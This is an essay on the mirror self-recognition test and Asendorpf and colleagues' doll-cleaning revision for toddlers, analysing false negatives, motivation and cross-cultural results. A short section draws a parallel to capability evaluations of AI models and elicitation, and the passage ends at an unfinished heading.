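# Lack of ability or lack of motive: the doll-cleaning mirror test and the evaluation of AI systems

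## What does the mirror test ask of a subject, and how can a subject fail it?

The mark test, or mirror test, is the standard experiment on whether an animal or a small child recognises its own reflection. An experimenter secretly puts a mark on the subject where the subject can see it only in a mirror, usually on the face. The subject passes if it looks in the mirror and then touches or inspects the mark on its own body, and fails if it does nothing about the mark. A failure has at least two explanations. The subject may lack the ability to recognise itself and take the image for a stranger, or it may recognise itself but not care about the mark, in which case the experimenter needs a different test to detect the ability.

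A poor test result can mean that a subject lacks an ability or lacks the motive to show it, and people who test AI models for dangerous abilities now face this ambiguity too. In 1996 the psychologists Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonnière tried to reduce it in toddlers. In *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II*, they had children help clean a marked doll before facing the mirror with a mark of their own. They were revising an older test. According to Bard, Todd and colleagues in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* (2006), the psychologist Gordon Gallup published a mark test for chimpanzees and monkeys in 1970, Beulah Amsterdam independently published one for infants in 1972, and the two traditions then diverged in method and scoring.

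### The test in chimpanzees and in infants

Gallup kept wild-born, preadolescent chimpanzees alone in small cages, each in an otherwise empty room and facing a full-length mirror, for ten days. *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977) reports that the animals at first bobbed, vocalised and threatened, as they would at another chimpanzee. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to groom parts of the body they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth and make faces. This persuaded Gallup that they recognised themselves, but he doubted that his impressions would persuade anyone else, so he added the mark as a more objective check.

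Gallup anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear with a red dye. He had tried the dye on his own skin some days earlier to make sure that it had no smell and could not be felt. When the chimpanzee woke, he counted how often it touched the marked spots without a mirror. Chimpanzees touch their faces anyway, so he needed this baseline to tell how many touches the mirror prompted. He then brought the mirror back and kept counting, and touches to the marks rose more than 25-fold. Gallup also marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They treated the reflection as another animal and ignored the dye, so the first group had apparently learnt to recognise themselves during their ten days with the mirror.

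In Amsterdam's version, the mother covertly puts a spot of rouge beside the infant's nose, and no anaesthetic is needed. Its scoring is looser than Gallup's. According to *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020), Gallup looked for a drop in social behaviour, a rise in self-directed behaviour, and more touches to the mark with the mirror than without it, whereas an infant could pass Amsterdam's test by touching the spot, turning its head to look at its nose, naming itself or pointing to itself. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito called the infant version less rigorous in *The Mirror Test*. They report that some infants use the reflection to investigate the mark from around 18 months, and most do by the age of two.

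Asendorpf and colleagues, who ran Amsterdam's procedure alongside their own revision of it, counted only touches as recognition. An experimenter played with the child in front of the mirror until the child had looked at its own face at least three times. The parent then wiped the child's nose and unobtrusively put a large dot of rouge under the right eye. Back at the mirror, the experimenter made sure the child again looked at its face at least three times, and asked, "Who is that?" The researchers classed a child as a recogniser if it tried to touch the mark, even if it reached for the matching place on the left side of its face. They scored children as ambiguous, rather than as nonrecognisers, if they stared at their reflection without moving for five seconds or more and never reached for the mark, or if they touched the nose or mouth instead. A child who studies its face that closely may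 well have recognised it but not reacted in the way the test requires.

### Six steps to a pass

A subject must complete several steps to pass the mirror test. Scientific American's *Kids (and Animals) Who Fail Classic Mirror Tests May Still Have Sense of Self* (2010) lists five: subjects must work out that the reflection is not somebody else, understand that it is themselves, find the mark, realise that it should not be there, and try to remove it. Hoffmann and colleagues needed a stricter breakdown because they wanted to make a humanoid robot pass. In their model, the subject identifies itself in the mirror, notices something on its face that does not belong there, and reaches for it. They add that a subject needs motivation to respond at all. Together, the two accounts give six steps.

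| Step | How a subject can fail at it | Chance of success (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the mirror | It avoids looking straight at a face | 0.90 |
| See the mark | The mark is small, or something else holds its attention | 0.90 |
| Recognise the image as itself | It takes the image for another individual | 1.00 |
| Judge the mark out of place | It has no idea that its face is normally clean | 0.80 |
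| Want to act on the mark | Spots on the skin do not bother it | 0.60 |
| Act | It cannot find the place on its own head | 0.95 |

Only the step of recognising the image is mirror self-recognition, the ability the experimenter wants to measure. A subject may do this by matching the image to a memory of its own appearance, or by noticing that the image moves whenever the subject does. The final reach is harder than it seems, because the subject sees the mark in the mirror but has to find it on its own head. Hoffmann and colleagues doubt that subjects work out the geometry. They think it more likely that a subject locates the mark by landmarks such as the nose or mouth, though nobody has yet shown how.

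With the invented figures in the table, the chance of a pass is the product of the six chances, where each one assumes that the steps before it have succeeded:

0.90 × 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 0.37

This subject always recognises itself but still fails the test 63% of the time. If its chance of wanting to act rises from 0.60 to 0.95 and everything else, including its ability, stays the same, the pass rate rises to about 58%.

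The pass rate alone does not show which factor is low. About 37 of a hundred subjects like the one in the table would pass, and the same number would pass if all hundred carried out every other step without fail but only 37 could recognise themselves. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, put the share of individuals that pass at only 30 to 40% even among great apes, elephants and magpies. They find it irrational to conclude that the individuals that pass are self-aware and the others of the same species are not, and they suggest that the more curious or sensitive ones bother with the mark. The pass rates are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it, because individuals can also differ in ability, as toddlers of the same age presumably do.

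Experimenters rely on their own tastes when they assume that a subject will judge the mark out of place and want to act on it. Gallup reasoned from his own case, recalling in Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror* that he thought it "pretty obvious" that if he saw marks on his face in a mirror, he would reach up and inspect them. That is a fair guess about a primate that grooms, but a poorer one about an elephant, which covers itself in mud and dirt on purpose, as the elephant researcher Joshua Plotnik pointed out to Scientific American. It may not even hold for all children. The psychologist Tanya Broesch and colleagues tested 82 children in Kenya, some as old as six, and two passed. Most of the others stood still and seemed deeply uncomfortable. Broesch takes the freezing as indirect evidence that they recognized themselves. She may be right, but a child might also freeze because a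 strange adult is watching.

An experimenter can check some of the steps separately. One control, which Gallup and colleagues regard as decisive, is a second mark on a part of the body that the subject can see directly, such as the wrist or belly. They report that animals that ignore the mark on the head do respond to the visible one, and conclude that a simple lack of attention or motivation cannot explain the failure. In *Wild recognition* (2025), a study of baboons, the experimenter used a laser dot in the same way. If a baboon ignores a dot on a part of its body that it can see directly, nothing can be inferred from its indifference to a dot that it could see only in the mirror. This is a good control, and it makes total indifference to marks an unlikely explanation, but an animal may still be less motivated to touch one mark than the other. Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*,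 noted that touching the wrist probably takes less energy and coordination than touching the head, and an animal with a mild interest in marks might touch only the one on its wrist.

### Wrong failures and wrong passes

A subject that has the ability can still fail the test, which is a false negative, or a subject that lacks it can pass, which is a false positive. Psychologists have argued over both kinds of error in the mark test, and the methods for catching them differ.

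Heyes raised the best-known suspicion of a false positive. In every successful test by Gallup's method, experimenters had watched the chimpanzees first without the mirror and then with it, a few hours after the anaesthetic, so the animals may have touched their faces more in the second period because the drug was wearing off. The effect was also smaller than Gallup's group totals suggested. Heyes cited an experiment in which 30 chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times in half an hour without a mirror and 3.9 times in half an hour with one, with enormous variation between animals. Gallup and colleagues replied that most researchers wait for a full recovery, sometimes for more than 24 hours. Their stronger evidence was a 1997 experiment by Daniel Povinelli and colleagues, who also counted touches to the unmarked eyebrow and ear. Chimpanzees recovering from a sedative would have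 no reason to prefer one side, but these touched the marked side almost exclusively, and only when they could see themselves.

Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately built a robot that gives a false positive on the mirror test, and they describe this openly. The robot compares its camera image with a learned picture of its own face, finds the patch that does not match, and touches the mark by moving its arm to a position it has learnt for that patch. Its makers assumed the step of recognising itself in the mirror and did not program it. A subject can therefore pass the test without the ability that the test is supposed to reveal.

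Whether a failure is a false negative depends on which ability the tester is trying to measure. Meltzoff (1990), in *Foundations for Developing a Concept of Self*, argued that an infant who has begun to form a concept of itself could still fail the mark test. He sat 14-month-olds, younger than the usual age for passing, opposite two adults. Whenever the infant made one of a few chosen movements with a toy, one adult copied it and the other made a different movement at the same time. The infants looked and smiled more at the adult who copied them, and more often tested that adult by deliberately changing their movements. If such an infant fails the mark test, the result may be correct about whether it recognizes itself in a mirror but a false negative for the sense of self, which many people want the test to measure.

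### The same problem in tests of AI models

All of these cases involve the difference between ability, which is what a subject can do, and performance, which is what it did in the test. Researchers who test AI models call what a model can do under suitable conditions its capability. They call an ability latent if the model has it but does not show it in a given test. Elicitation is their word for changing the prompts, tools, incentives or training so that the model shows the abilities it has. In these terms, cleaning the doll with the child was an attempt at elicitation.

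A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding a security flaw in software or correcting a faulty laboratory protocol, and compare its score with a threshold or with the scores of human experts. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes run some of their own. A success is fairly easy to interpret if the model had not seen the answers beforehand, because a model that has broken into a test network can break into similar networks. But many decisions depend on failures. If evaluators find that a model cannot help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the developer can justify releasing it with lighter safeguards, and a government has less reason to intervene. If that finding is a false negative, the model is released without the safeguards its real abilities require.

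An AI model can fail a test in at least as many ways as a toddler can fail the mirror test. It can misread the instructions, lack a tool that the task requires, stop too early or decline to answer, and none of these shows that it lacks the ability being tested. Some of these failures can be called motivational, provided that "motivation" means only what disposes a model to use an ability in a given situation and doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Evaluators try to rule out such causes by rewording the task, supplying tools, allowing more attempts or training the model further on similar problems. What a failure shows depends as much on how thoroughly they did this as on the score.

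## What did the doll-cleaning experiment do, and what did it find?

In the doll-cleaning experiment, Asendorpf and colleagues tested only toddlers, all born in Munich. Their procedure revises the infant version of the mark test, not Gallup's version for chimpanzees. People often cite the experiment as a reason to think that elephants or apes that ignore a mark might pass if they cared about it, but only experiments on animals can show whether the result carries over to them.

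The researchers mainly wanted to know whether children begin to recognise themselves at about the same time as they begin to coordinate their play with other people. To find out, they had to sort toddlers by whether they recognised themselves. The classic mirror test left them unsure about some of the children, so their second aim was to improve it.

### Two groups of toddlers

The researchers wrote to the parents of all 473 children born in Munich during three months of 1990, and 161 agreed to take part. They left out 52 children whose parents reported a risk factor such as a premature birth, and later dropped five who were ill or very tired on the day. The remaining 104 children were between 18.2 and 18.9 months old. About half of children pass the classic test at that age, so the researchers could expect many to pass and many to fail.

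The first 45 children took the classic test and the next 59 took the revised one. Each session began with play in front of the mirror. In the classic test, the experimenter never mentioned the mark. The revised test went as follows.

1. The experimenter showed the child a big doll with a spot of rouge under its right eye. She said that the doll had a mark, held out a paper tissue and asked, "Can you help me clean the doll?"
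2. If the child did nothing, she repeated the invitation up to twice, and then cleaned the doll herself while trying to draw the child in. Afterwards she announced that the mark had gone and that the face was clean.
3. She removed the doll, and the two of them played at the mirror for another minute or more. The parent then secretly put rouge under the child's right eye.
4. When the child came back to the mirror, the experimenter said, "Oh, look, there is a mark!" She pointed neither at the child nor at the reflection, and she repeated the remark up to twice.
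5. If the child still had not reached for its own mark, she offered it a tissue, said that there was a mark on the face, and asked, "Can you help me to clean the face?" She could repeat this up to twice as well.

She asked the child to clean "the face" and never said "your face", so the child had to work out whose face she meant. The doll was gone by then, and the only dirty face in sight was the one in the mirror.

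Children who reached for their own mark at step 4 counted as immediate recognisers, and those who did so only at step 5 counted as delayed recognisers if they were watching themselves in the mirror at the time. The experimenter had to decide on the spot whether to go on to the tissue and could easily have missed a quick touch, so a second experimenter watched the video from outside the room and advised her through earphones. Two observers later scored the recordings independently and disagreed about only two children in each group.

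### Where the extra passes came from

Five children refused to play in front of the mirror, three in the classic group and two in the revised group. The researchers excluded one more child from the revised group because the dot of rouge was too small. The table gives the results for the other 98.

| Outcome | Classic test (42 children) | Revised test (56 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate recogniser | 19 (45%) | 25 (45%) |
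| Delayed recogniser | not possible | 9 (16%) |
| *All recognisers* | *19 (45%)* | *34 (61%)* |
| Nonrecogniser | 12 (29%) | 16 (29%) |
| Ambiguous | 11 (26%) | 6 (11%) |

In both groups, 45% of the children were immediate recognisers. By step 4, the children in the revised group had seen a marked doll and watched the mark come off, most likely after helping to clean it, and the experimenter had told them up to three times that there was a mark. None of this visibly raised the share that touched their own faces, and the whole gain came after the tissue and the request.

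The doll may still have mattered. A child who had never cleaned the doll might not have known what to do with a tissue and a request to clean "the face", and the researchers had no group that received the tissue and the request without the doll. The groups were also small, so the identical 45% is compatible with a true effect of the first four steps of up to about 20 percentage points in either direction.

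The share of nonrecognisers was also the same in both groups, so the new recognisers appear to have replaced ambiguous children almost one for one. Asendorpf and colleagues inferred that most children who stare at their reflection and do nothing in the classic test would have cleaned their faces if someone had asked. That fits their suspicion about these children, and an earlier sample of 113 Munich children aged 19 months gives it some support. When the researchers re-examined those recordings, they found that the classic test had left 22% of the children ambiguous, so the 26% was not just a chance result. But the inference compares different children, and it is partly luck that two small groups agreed to the percentage point on two outcomes. The researchers also did not report how many of the nine delayed recognisers had been staring at the mirror before the tissue came out.

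### How firm is the difference between the groups?

In the revised test, 61% of children were recognisers, compared with 45% in the classic test, a difference of about 15 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with these counts, runs from roughly −4 to 35 points, so the revision may have helped about a third of the children to pass, or none of them.

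The researchers compared how the children in each group divided into recognisers, nonrecognisers and ambiguous cases, and got p = .11. If the two procedures worked alike, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and psychologists usually require less than 5%. Comparing passes with all other results, using the same counts, gives a p-value of about .13.

Comparing only the ambiguous children is more favorable to the revised test, and it is fair because the researchers had predicted that there would be fewer of them. The fall from 26% to 11% gives a p-value of about .045, or .08 with the usual correction for small samples, which is borderline at best. Asendorpf and colleagues say in their results section that the change was not significant, but they write in their abstract that the classic test "was shown to produce false negatives". The difference between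 the groups doesn't support a claim that strong. They would have needed around 160 children in each group for a good chance of detecting a gain of this size.

The researchers also did not assign children to the groups at random. They tested every child in the classic group before any child in the revised group, and they warn that this order could have affected the result. For instance, the experimenter had already played in front of a mirror with 42 toddlers before she introduced the doll, and she may have become better at putting them at ease. The groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, number of siblings or experience with other children. Among the children whom the researchers could classify, 78% of girls recognised themselves, compared with 54% of boys. But even if the share of girls had been ten percentage points higher in the revised group, that would have raised its pass rate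 by only two or three points. The groups may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded, and the effect of such differences is harder to rule out.

Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear, because the revised test changed six things at once: the doll, the extra minute at the mirror, the announcement of the mark, the number of prompts, the tissue and the request. Any of these could have produced the gain, and not all of them would have done so by giving the child a motive. The request, for example, also tells the child what the adult wants.

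### The nine children who changed their response

There is better evidence for false negatives within the revised group. Thirty-one children in it did not reach for the mark when the experimenter announced it, but nine of them did a little later, when she gave them a tissue and asked for help. This change is clear without a comparison group, and a toddler is unlikely to have learnt to recognise itself in the few moments between the two prompts. If the nine recognised themselves when they cleaned their faces, the first four steps had given nine false negatives. The classic test would probably have given them too, because its experimenter never mentioned the mark.

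An earlier study suggests that they didn't simply need another chance. In *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness* (Asendorpf and Baudonniere, 1993), 54 of the 19-month-olds mentioned above failed the classic test. A day or two later, 53 of them took the same test again, and three passed. That is about 6%, compared with 29% who passed after the tissue and the request. The gap is wide, though the comparison is loose, because the children in the earlier study were slightly older and made their second attempt days later instead of straight away.

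Asendorpf and colleagues gave two reasons for believing that the nine recognised themselves and were not just doing what the experimenter seemed to want. The first is based on how these children behaved in a different task, and the second on what a child would do if it were merely repeating the routine with the doll.

### A check against imitation

The different task was synchronic imitation, in which two partners play at the same time with the same kind of toy, in a similar way, and pay attention to each other. The researchers expected toddlers who recognise themselves to be good at it, because they thought that both abilities depend on the capacity to form what they call secondary representations. These concern things a child is not perceiving, such as a past or pretended event, and children begin to form them in their second year. Infants can already form primary representations, which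 are more or less accurate pictures of what is in front of them. To recognise itself in a mirror, a child has to connect the image with a secondary representation of itself. To keep up a game of imitation with a stranger, it has to represent what the stranger means to do. Asendorpf (2002), in *Self-awareness, other-awareness, and secondary representation*, describes the idea as a link between French studies of how toddlers communicate and theories of how children come to understand minds, especially that of the psychologist Josef Perner.

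Asendorpf and Baudonniere had found in 1993 that passing the mirror test was strongly associated with synchronic imitation. They put toddlers who had never met in a room with two of every toy. Ten of the 12 pairs in which both children had passed the mirror test kept up synchronic imitation for at least 20 seconds, compared with one in nine pairs in which both had failed.

In the 1996 study, the partner was the adult experimenter who had run the mirror test, and she did not know the hypotheses. She had five pairs of toys. With the frogs, for example, she made one croak, offered the other to the child, continued for 15 seconds, then switched to laying her frog down to sleep and snoring. The researchers counted a child as imitating for as long as the child did the same thing with their own toy and looked at her at least every ten seconds. Children from both mirror tests took part, but the researchers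 left those with ambiguous results out of the analysis.

| Group | Children | Episodes of imitation (mean) | Length of an episode (mean, seconds) | Total time imitating (mean, seconds) | Standard deviation of total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonrecognisers | 27 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Immediate recognisers | 42 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| Delayed recognisers | 9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 18.9 | 27.3 |

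Recognisers as a whole imitated for more than twice as long as nonrecognisers, and 17 of the 51 recognisers imitated for more than ten seconds at a stretch, compared with one of the 27 nonrecognisers. The delayed recognisers resembled the immediate ones. They imitated for an average of nearly 19 seconds, whereas false positives should have averaged close to the nonrecognisers' six seconds.

This was a sensible check, and the averages are in the expected direction, but they come from nine children. Their standard deviation is larger than their mean, so one or two keen imitators probably account for much of the 19 seconds. Asendorpf and colleagues found no significant difference between delayed and immediate recognisers and took this as confirmation of the revised test. But with nine children, they could have missed a large difference. The delayed recognisers do not reliably differ from the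 nonrecognisers either, since a test that allows for the two groups' unequal spread gives about p = .2 for the difference in total time. The figures would look much the same if a few of the nine had not recognised themselves.

A reviewer of the paper suggested that the link between mirrors and imitation might instead arise because some toddlers are simply more sociable. They would take more interest in faces, including the one in the mirror, and be readier to join in a stranger's game. The researchers concede that their data cannot rule this out. The problem particularly affects the delayed recognisers, who touched their faces only when an adult asked for help. A child who likes to go along with an adult might both wipe its face on request and copy her frog, so its imitation would be little evidence of whether it knew itself in the mirror.

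Another result makes it less likely that sociability explains everything. The experimenter also spent up to five minutes copying whatever the child did. The researchers looked for moments when the child noticed this and tested her by switching quickly between actions while watching her response. They found such episodes in 57% of recognisers and 56% of nonrecognisers. If nonrecognisers were less interested in people, fewer of them should have tested her. Recognisers did vary their actions faster, though, with 10.5 different actions a minute against 8.0 for nonrecognisers.

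### Would a copying child have wiped the mirror?

The other reason concerns the doll, because the first part of the session might have taught a child to wipe the dirty face when this woman holds out a tissue and talks about a mark. Asendorpf and colleagues argued that a child who had learnt only that, and did not understand its reflection, would wipe the mirror, since the dirty face was visible there and wiping the glass was easiest. The delayed recognisers wiped their own faces instead, so they must have understood that the mark was on them.

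The argument is neat, but the researchers did not report how many children wiped the mirror, which would have helped to test it. If many of the 16 nonrecognisers had done so, copying would seem to lead children to wipe the mirror, and the nine who wiped their faces would stand out. If hardly any had, there would be little reason to think that a child who is copying wipes the mirror.

In *Understanding the self in relation to others*, Kampis, Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues tested whether toddlers can find a place on their own face after seeing it on someone else's. Each of 102 Danish-speaking children, aged 16 to 26 months, saw a parent with a sticker on the cheek or forehead. The parent had put it on out of the child's sight, so the child had no action to copy. The child was then given a sticker but no mirror. Fifty children put the sticker on their own cheek or forehead, and all 50 chose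 the same place as their parent.

Seventy-nine of these children had also taken a mirror test, and 23 had failed it. Eight of the 23 still put the sticker in the matching place. They could match a place on another face to the same place on their own, although they had neither touched the mark nor named themselves in front of the mirror.

Asendorpf and colleagues put rouge under the right eye of both the doll and the child. A toddler who mistook their reflection for another child with a dirty cheek, or who merely remembered where the doll had been dirty, could therefore have wiped the correct spot on their own face. The sticker study does not show that any of the nine did this. Putting on a sticker like one's mother's is more appealing than wiping off a mark one cannot feel, and some of the eight may have been false negatives. But the study weakens the assumption that a child without self-recognition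 would wipe only the mirror.

The rule that a delayed recogniser had to be watching itself in the mirror gives some protection, since a child working from memory would not need to look. A control group would have given more protection. The experimenter could have taken some children through the whole routine with no rouge on their faces, or with the mirror covered, and counted how many wiped their cheeks when she asked. Gallup had a baseline of this kind for his chimpanzees. Some of the nine children probably recognised themselves all along, but without a baseline nobody can say how many.

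Asendorpf and colleagues were dissatisfied with their test. It left six children unclassified and, like the classic test, depended on children expecting their faces to be clean, so they called for new tests that did not use marks on faces. They also advised researchers to study children of 16 or 17 months, because 61% passed at 18 months, which implied that half of all children recognise themselves earlier than psychologists had thought.

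Some later researchers kept using mark tests without the doll. Kampis and colleagues asked children who was in the mirror and accepted the child's own name as a pass. In *A longitudinal study of the emerging self*, which followed children from nine months to four years, the experimenter might move a puppet in front of the mirror to get the child to look, but never asked the child to clean a puppet.

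## Was the cause motivation, or did the children not know what was wanted?

Asendorpf and colleagues gave two different explanations for the nine children who cleaned their faces only when the experimenter asked. They wrote that the classic test assumes every child who sees the mark wants to clean it off, and that their results suggest this is wrong. On this explanation, the children would have lacked a motive because they didn't mind having a dirty face. They also wrote that the doll had apparently helped the children to "understand that a mark on their face should be cleaned", which would mean the children had lacked information, because they didn't know that the dirt was supposed to come off.

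The experimenter's request could have given the child either a motive or an understanding of what was wanted. Within a few seconds, the child learnt that the mark should be removed, that an adult wanted this done and that touching the mark was allowed.

### What each explanation predicts

| Why the child had not touched the mark | What should happen if this is right |
|---|---|
| It did not care about the mark | An announcement of the mark changes little, but a reason to act, such as a request or a prize, makes the child touch it |
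| It did not know that marks should come off | Cleaning the doll is enough, without a request |
| It had not noticed the mark | The announcement is enough |
| It was waiting for permission | It hesitates or freezes, and hearing that it may touch its face is enough |
| It did not recognise itself, and later just did as the adult asked | It wipes its face on request just as often when there is no mark |

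The children had probably noticed the mark. They had all looked at their marked faces in the mirror, and the experimenter had announced the mark with a word she had just used about the doll. If many children had overlooked the mark, the announcement should have led a larger share to reach for it than in the classic test, but the share was no larger.

This also counts against the idea that the children learnt from the doll that marks should come off, because that lesson ended before the announcement. But it doesn't refute the idea, because the experimenter had held out a tissue when she asked for help with the doll, and a child who had learnt the routine might have waited for a tissue before cleaning its own face.

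The other three explanations all predict that extra children will respond only after the request. This is what happened, so the timing cannot distinguish between them. The whole effect can be called motivation if the word means whatever disposes a child to use an ability, but then the request motivated all of the nine who recognised themselves by definition. The narrower claim that they did not care about the mark is more interesting. According to HuffPost, the psychologist Philippe Rochat holds a similar view about children under two. However, the request gave the nine a reason to help an adult and instructions for doing so, but no new reason to mind the rouge.

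### What toddlers expect to see in the mirror

Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter (2006) ran three studies with 144 toddlers aged 18 and 24 months, secretly putting stickers on their legs and faces where the toddlers could see them only in a mirror. The toddlers touched the leg and face stickers at similar rates. They would probably have done better with their legs if they often failed the usual test because they had some special reason to leave their faces alone, or because they could not find the right place on their heads.

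The researchers then disguised the toddlers' legs before putting the sticker on, and the toddlers failed to touch it. In the last study, toddlers had 30 seconds to look at their disguised legs before the test, and they touched the leg sticker as often as the one on the face. They had learnt what their legs now looked like, but had been given no new motive to touch the sticker.

Nielsen and colleagues conclude that toddlers pass the mark test by comparing the mirror image with what they expect to see. A toddler without the right expectation could fail either by not recognising the strange legs as its own, or by recognising them and taking the sticker for part of the disguise. Only the second would be a false negative. Neither is a likely explanation for the nine children in Munich, who had all played in front of the mirror with clean faces shortly before the parent applied the rouge.

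Practice at touching one's own face may also matter. UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* describes an experiment in which researchers put small vibrating discs on the foreheads and cheeks of toddlers, starting at about 14 months. Those prompted to touch their faces recognised themselves earlier than the others. The senior author, Jeffrey Lockman, believes that babies develop self-awareness by touching their own bodies. The prompted toddlers may also have become better at finding a spot on their heads. Either process could help a child pass at a younger age, but neither could have happened between the announcement of the mark and the offer of a tissue.

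A child must also decide whether a mark is wrong, and the people around them could influence that decision. In 2012 Rochat, Broesch and Jayne gave a mirror test to 86 children and, for some of them, marked everyone else in the room as well. Similar proportions passed in both conditions, but the children surrounded by marked people hesitated more. Most children who would normally touch a mark apparently did so even when everyone else had one, which makes it less likely that children must think a mark is wrong before they will touch it. They may touch it simply out of curiosity. But with 86 children divided between two conditions, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of 15 points, the size of the whole gain in the doll-cleaning experiment.

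### Children who stand still

The hesitation resembles, in a mild form, the freezing that Broesch saw in Kenya. The children in her international sample were 18 months to six years old, and in several places outside the West almost none of them touched the mark. Broesch and colleagues suggested that children brought up to be compliant may think the experimenter put the mark there on purpose, and so wait for permission to touch it. The psychologist Robert Mitchell gave Scientific American a slightly different account, in which children from cultures that value the group are not supposed to look different and are stunned when they see that they do.

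Heidi Keller, a psychologist who had earlier found low pass rates among younger Nso children in Cameroon, expected such children to pass eventually. In her view, parents who encourage independence, for instance through a lot of face-to-face contact, help a child think of itself as a separate individual sooner. Broesch's explanation implies that many failures are false negatives and may persist for years, whereas Keller's implies that most failures at 18 months are true negatives and that the pass rate will rise with age.

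Freezing doesn't settle the question. The Kenyan children did not smile at their reflections or greet them, as they might another child, but a shy child might not greet a stranger either. It would help to know whether the same children froze at the mirror before anyone marked them, because if they did, the mark did not cause the freezing.

The doll-cleaning test would be a good way to find out whether the Kenyan children were waiting for permission. Some children in Munich behaved a little like them, staring at their reflections without moving. Fewer did this in the revised test, although the difference was borderline. If most of the Kenyan children recognized themselves and only politeness held them back, many should wipe their faces when an adult asks them to.

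### Scottish, Turkish and Zambian toddlers

In *Cultural differences in self-recognition*, Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues (2016) compared two tests of self-awareness, one of which included a request. They visited 86 mothers and their children, aged 15 to 18 months, in Dundee, Istanbul and the rural Zambian town of Ikelenge. In the mirror test, the mother discreetly put a sticker on the child's forehead, and the child passed by reaching for it without prompting.

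The other test used a toy shopping trolley with a mat attached to its axle. The researcher stood the child on the mat and encouraged the child to push the trolley to its mother, about two metres away. The trolley would not move properly while the child's weight was on the mat, so the child had to realise that its own body was the obstacle and step off. A child who pushed five times without stepping off failed. The pass rates below come from Jarrett (2016), *Cross-cultural studies of toddler self-awareness have been using an unfair test*.

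| | Scottish | Turkish | Zambian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly played with a mirror | over 90% | over 90% | 15% |
| Share of the mother's phrases that told the child what to do | 27% | 57% | 91% |
| Passed the mirror test | 47% | 41% | 15% |
| Passed the trolley test | 23% | 57% | 50% |

The Zambian children did worst on the mirror test, where nobody told them what to do, and much better on the trolley test, which came with a request. We would expect this pattern from children who wait for instructions. Their mothers gave directions in nine out of ten phrases during a short game with stacking cups, and across the whole sample, children whose mothers gave more directions were less likely to pass the mirror test. But once the researchers took account of where the children lived, no single measure of the mothers' behaviour predicted success. The Scottish children did worse on the trolley test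 than on the mirror test, despite the request, so the tests must differ in some other way too.

The Zambian advantage on the trolley task is also less secure than it looks. None of the Zambian children had seen such a toy before, and Ross and colleagues excluded nine of the 33 because they refused to go near it. If those nine count as failures, the Zambian pass rate falls from 50% to 36% while the Scottish rate stays at 23%, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The Zambian children may also have been less at ease in general, because a foreign researcher with a translator tested them on school grounds, whereas a local researcher tested the Scottish children at home.

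The trolley test cannot show that the Zambian children's failures at the mirror were false negatives, although Jarrett's headline calls the mirror test unfair. A child can understand that its weight is holding down a mat and still take its reflection for somebody else. Children who passed one test were no more likely to pass the other, either overall or within any of the three countries. As far as anyone can tell, then, the children who solved the trolley problem were not the ones who recognised themselves but did not reach for the mark.

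There is little evidence for the obvious explanation, that the children differed in their experience with mirrors. Ross and colleagues let every child play at the mirror before the test, and they cite a 1986 study by Priel and de Schonen in which Bedouin infants who had never used a mirror passed at the same age as Israeli infants who had. They also cite a larger 2012 comparison by Kärtner, Keller, Chaudhary and Yovsi of children aged 16 to 21 months in Germany, India and Cameroon. Repeated mirror tests did not make these children recognise themselves any sooner, even in groups that had begun with very little experience of mirrors.

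Kärtner and colleagues found higher pass rates in German and Indian cities than in Indian and Cameroonian villages. Mothers' stated goals for their children, independence or close ties with others, predicted the results better than location did. *Early socio-cognitive development*, the University of Münster's summary of the group's research, reports that children in different cultures develop a sense of self at different ages, and that the researchers assessed this by children's use of personal pronouns as well as by the mirror. A child can say "me" without caring about a spot of rouge, so this is some reason to think that the delay is real.

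### Checking motivation in Vanuatu

In a doctoral thesis that Broesch later supervised, Cebioglu (2019) tested several of these explanations with infants aged 18 to 22 months. In urban Canada 68% passed, compared with 7% in rural Vanuatu, in the South Pacific. Cebioglu concluded that the low rate in Vanuatu was not due to a lack of motivation to touch marks, a failure to understand how mirrors correspond to the world, or a more general difficulty with representation. These results cast doubt on the idea that most non-Western failures are false negatives.

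The best predictor of a pass was how much a mother imitated her infant while they played with toys. Cebioglu found the same link in a second study, conducted entirely in urban Canada, after allowing for the infants' temperaments. Local customs about marks and strangers can't so easily explain differences between children in the same city. The link doesn't prove that imitation helps infants to recognise themselves, since mothers may also imitate an infant more if it is more responsive.

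Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues, in *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers* (2026), followed this up by testing 56 children aged 17 to 36 months in a farming community in Vanuatu. Of these, 29% passed. The youngest was 24 months old, and most children were passing by the time they turned three. Keller's account predicts this kind of rise. If the children had been failing out of politeness, it is hard to see why they would have become less polite as they approached three, though they might have become less shy.

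The researchers also put a mark on the children's legs, and recorded whether they groomed themselves or looked embarrassed in front of the mirror. Children who passed the usual test were more likely to respond to the leg mark, groom themselves and look embarrassed. The leg result is ambiguous, because a child with no interest in marks would ignore both marks. Embarrassment is more informative, because if many of the children who failed had recognised themselves but left the mark alone, they should have looked embarrassed about as often as those who passed.

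A request to clean the face would probably not have closed the gap between Vanuatu and Canada. Suppose 29% of the infants who failed Cebioglu's test in each country had responded to such a request, as in Munich. The pass rate would have risen from 7% to about 34% in Vanuatu, and from 68% to about 77% in Canada. This estimate is rough, because a request might have a much larger effect on children who are used to following directions.

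### Which explanations survive

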